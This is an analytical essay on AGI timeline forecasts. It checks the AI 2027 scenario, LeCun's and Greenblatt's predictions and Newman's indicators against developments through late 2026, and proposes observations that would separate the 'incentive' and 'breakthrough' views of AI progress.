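*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a more detailed test. It describes how AI might automate coding and then become superintelligent during 2027, with figures that readers can check as events unfold.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace during 2025. They raised this to 75% with more data, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Progress on fixing software faults was slower than predicted. In the scenario, models scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real model reached 74.5%. Revenue was higher than predicted, with Anthropic earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, by Todd's account,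 compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the scenario.

The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. Its largest error was about how high AI would rank among the public's concerns.

Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace could still match what one of its writers thought likely. In a reply to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, he said the scenario was faster than about 80% of the futures he considered possible.

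The speed-up that AI gives to AI research is the measure that matters most for the date of AGI, and it has swung the furthest. In August, it was well behind the scenario, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead. Actual research can't have changed that much in three months. Most of the swing must come from how hard the speed-up is to measure, so neither figure is good evidence of whether the scenario's central mechanism is on schedule.

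### LeCun's table

People who think AGI still needs a conceptual breakthrough have made fewer checkable predictions, but Yann LeCun made one of the clearest in 2022, on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*. He believed that no text in the world explains that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this.

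GPT-4 answered LeCun's question correctly in 2023. Most of its training text was older than the interview, so it probably wasn't trained on other people's discussions of the example. LeCun chose the example himself to show what text leaves out, so GPT-4's correct answer is evidence against his view. People may never write down that objects move with tables, but they write about spilled coffee, removal vans and tablecloth tricks, and a model can apparently infer the rest.

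GPT-4's correct answer about the table is compatible with his wider argument about how animals learn, and hardly tests it. He said that a reinforcement learning system without a model of the world would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times before it learned not to, whereas a teenager knows in advance what will happen. He also said text was easier than video because a model can score every word in the dictionary, but nobody knew how to score every way a video might continue.

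LeCun still makes the general claim. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* (2024), he says that "the type of LLMs that we are working with today" will not acquire an intuitive grasp of physics. That version is safer and much harder to check, because developers change the type of LLM almost every year.

Marcus criticised GPT-2 for failing at simple reasoning, such as counting trophies on a table. Scott Alexander put the same questions to a larger successor in *My Bet* (Astral Codex Ten), and it did much better. He also tried variants of each question, in case OpenAI had corrected Marcus's examples by hand. The failures of current models have been a poor guide to what later models can't do.

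Sceptics and some of their opponents expected too little originality from AI. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list from 2025, predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The *AI 2027* writer who replied agreed with that prediction. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found the core of the new 3-SAT algorithm. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, had also doubted that LLMs could produce insights near the frontier of knowledge. He withdrew the objection in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) because LLMs had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.

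### The jump that didn't come

Some people who expected scaling to work were also disappointed. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought that much more reinforcement learning and bigger training runs might bring very fast progress that year, possibly including an eight-hour time horizon by August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, without any very large jump in ability.

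Time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the longer-term rate of about every 210 days. But Greenblatt thought the speedup might have been a one-time jump when OpenAI released its o3 model, with progress then returning to roughly the old rate. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

His finding counts against the hope that a big enough budget produces a sudden leap. It is weaker evidence against scaling, because the usual scaling laws predict steady gains. One reader asked whether he was concluding too much from one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

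Greenblatt expected AI time horizons to double every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028, which implies about 15 hours in November 2026. METR then reported up to 27 hours, four or five months ahead of his forecast, though it had changed its tasks in the meantime. Greenblatt had already reversed his view by then. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, slightly above his original estimate.

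The fast trend could still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that it depends on companies rapidly increasing reinforcement learning, which they probably can't keep doing for much more than another year. Horizons would then return to their slower pre-2024 growth. No such slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

In his August post, Greenblatt also predicted that if AI fully automates AI research before 2028, it will probably be because of a large, trend-breaking breakthrough rather than steady progress with known methods. That prediction is still open, and the AI Futures Project now expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027. If they arrive on time and nobody can identify such a breakthrough, that will be much stronger evidence for the incentive view than any benchmark result.

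### Which observations would separate the views?

At the start of 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman described a slow and a fast path to AGI in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* and listed signs that would show which one the world was on. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. Even on the fast path, he struggled to imagine it arriving before the end of 2028 unless researchers got lucky with several breakthroughs.

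| Newman's sign of a fast path | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving, perhaps to superhuman scores on very hard tests | Yes, most clearly in mathematics |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Yes |
| People use AI for longer and longer tasks | Yes, mainly in software |
| AI handles messy work that depends on context from across a company | Partly |
| Models learn continuously | Only through notes and limited updates to their weights |
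| At least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | None that is publicly known |

Most of the signs that have appeared are ones companies could pay for with known methods, while those Newman thought would need new ideas have appeared partly or not at all. This gives both sides some support. Progress has been about as fast as on Newman's fast path without the yearly breakthroughs he thought it required, but the abilities he expected from those breakthroughs are still weak. Companies also publish much less than they used to, so outsiders could have missed a breakthrough.

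Learning on the job would be a more informative test than another benchmark. Newman wants to see a system get better at selling a product over 500 pitches, and make progress on a hard problem after struggling with it for several days. An employer could test for this kind of learning by comparing a copy of a model that had worked at the firm for six months with a new copy that had the same documents. If the experienced copy did much better on new work, it would have learned something that the firm had not written down.

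How developers got models to learn on the job would matter as much as whether they did. Better notes and cheaper retraining would favour the incentive view. A new way of updating a network would favour the breakthrough view, especially if it came from a small laboratory. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded such a laboratory, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. He says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also thinks continual backpropagation, a method he helped develop, can stop networks from forgetting old skills as they learn new ones. If LLM companies had to adopt something like it before their models could learn on the job, he would have been right that money alone was not enough.

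Success in unfamiliar work would test Chollet's view that intelligence lies in learning from little experience. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments in which an agent gets no instructions and has to work out the goal, already provides some evidence. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The model also needed fewer actions than the median person. This is a strong result for an LLM on a test from Chollet's own organisation, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models can only repeat what they have practised.

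But these environments are small and respond at once, and a developer can build thousands like them for training. A job gives slower and vaguer feedback. A fairer test would use a whole occupation that the developer had left out of its training environments, and have experienced workers judge the results after several months. Suppose people who stress incentives gave a 60% chance of success by 2029 with no new method, and those who stress breakthroughs gave 10%. A success would multiply the odds in favour of the incentive view by six, and a failure would cut them by more than half.

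A new learning method found by AI would be the hardest result to interpret, because it would support both sides. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, by which Anthropic means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Somebody still has to decide which tasks are worth doing. The new method would have to come from an AI that wasn't told where to look, let models learn something they couldn't learn before, and achieve what more spending on the old methods would not have. It would then show both that an idea was missing, as people who stress breakthroughs argue, and that companies could buy it, as people who stress incentives argue.
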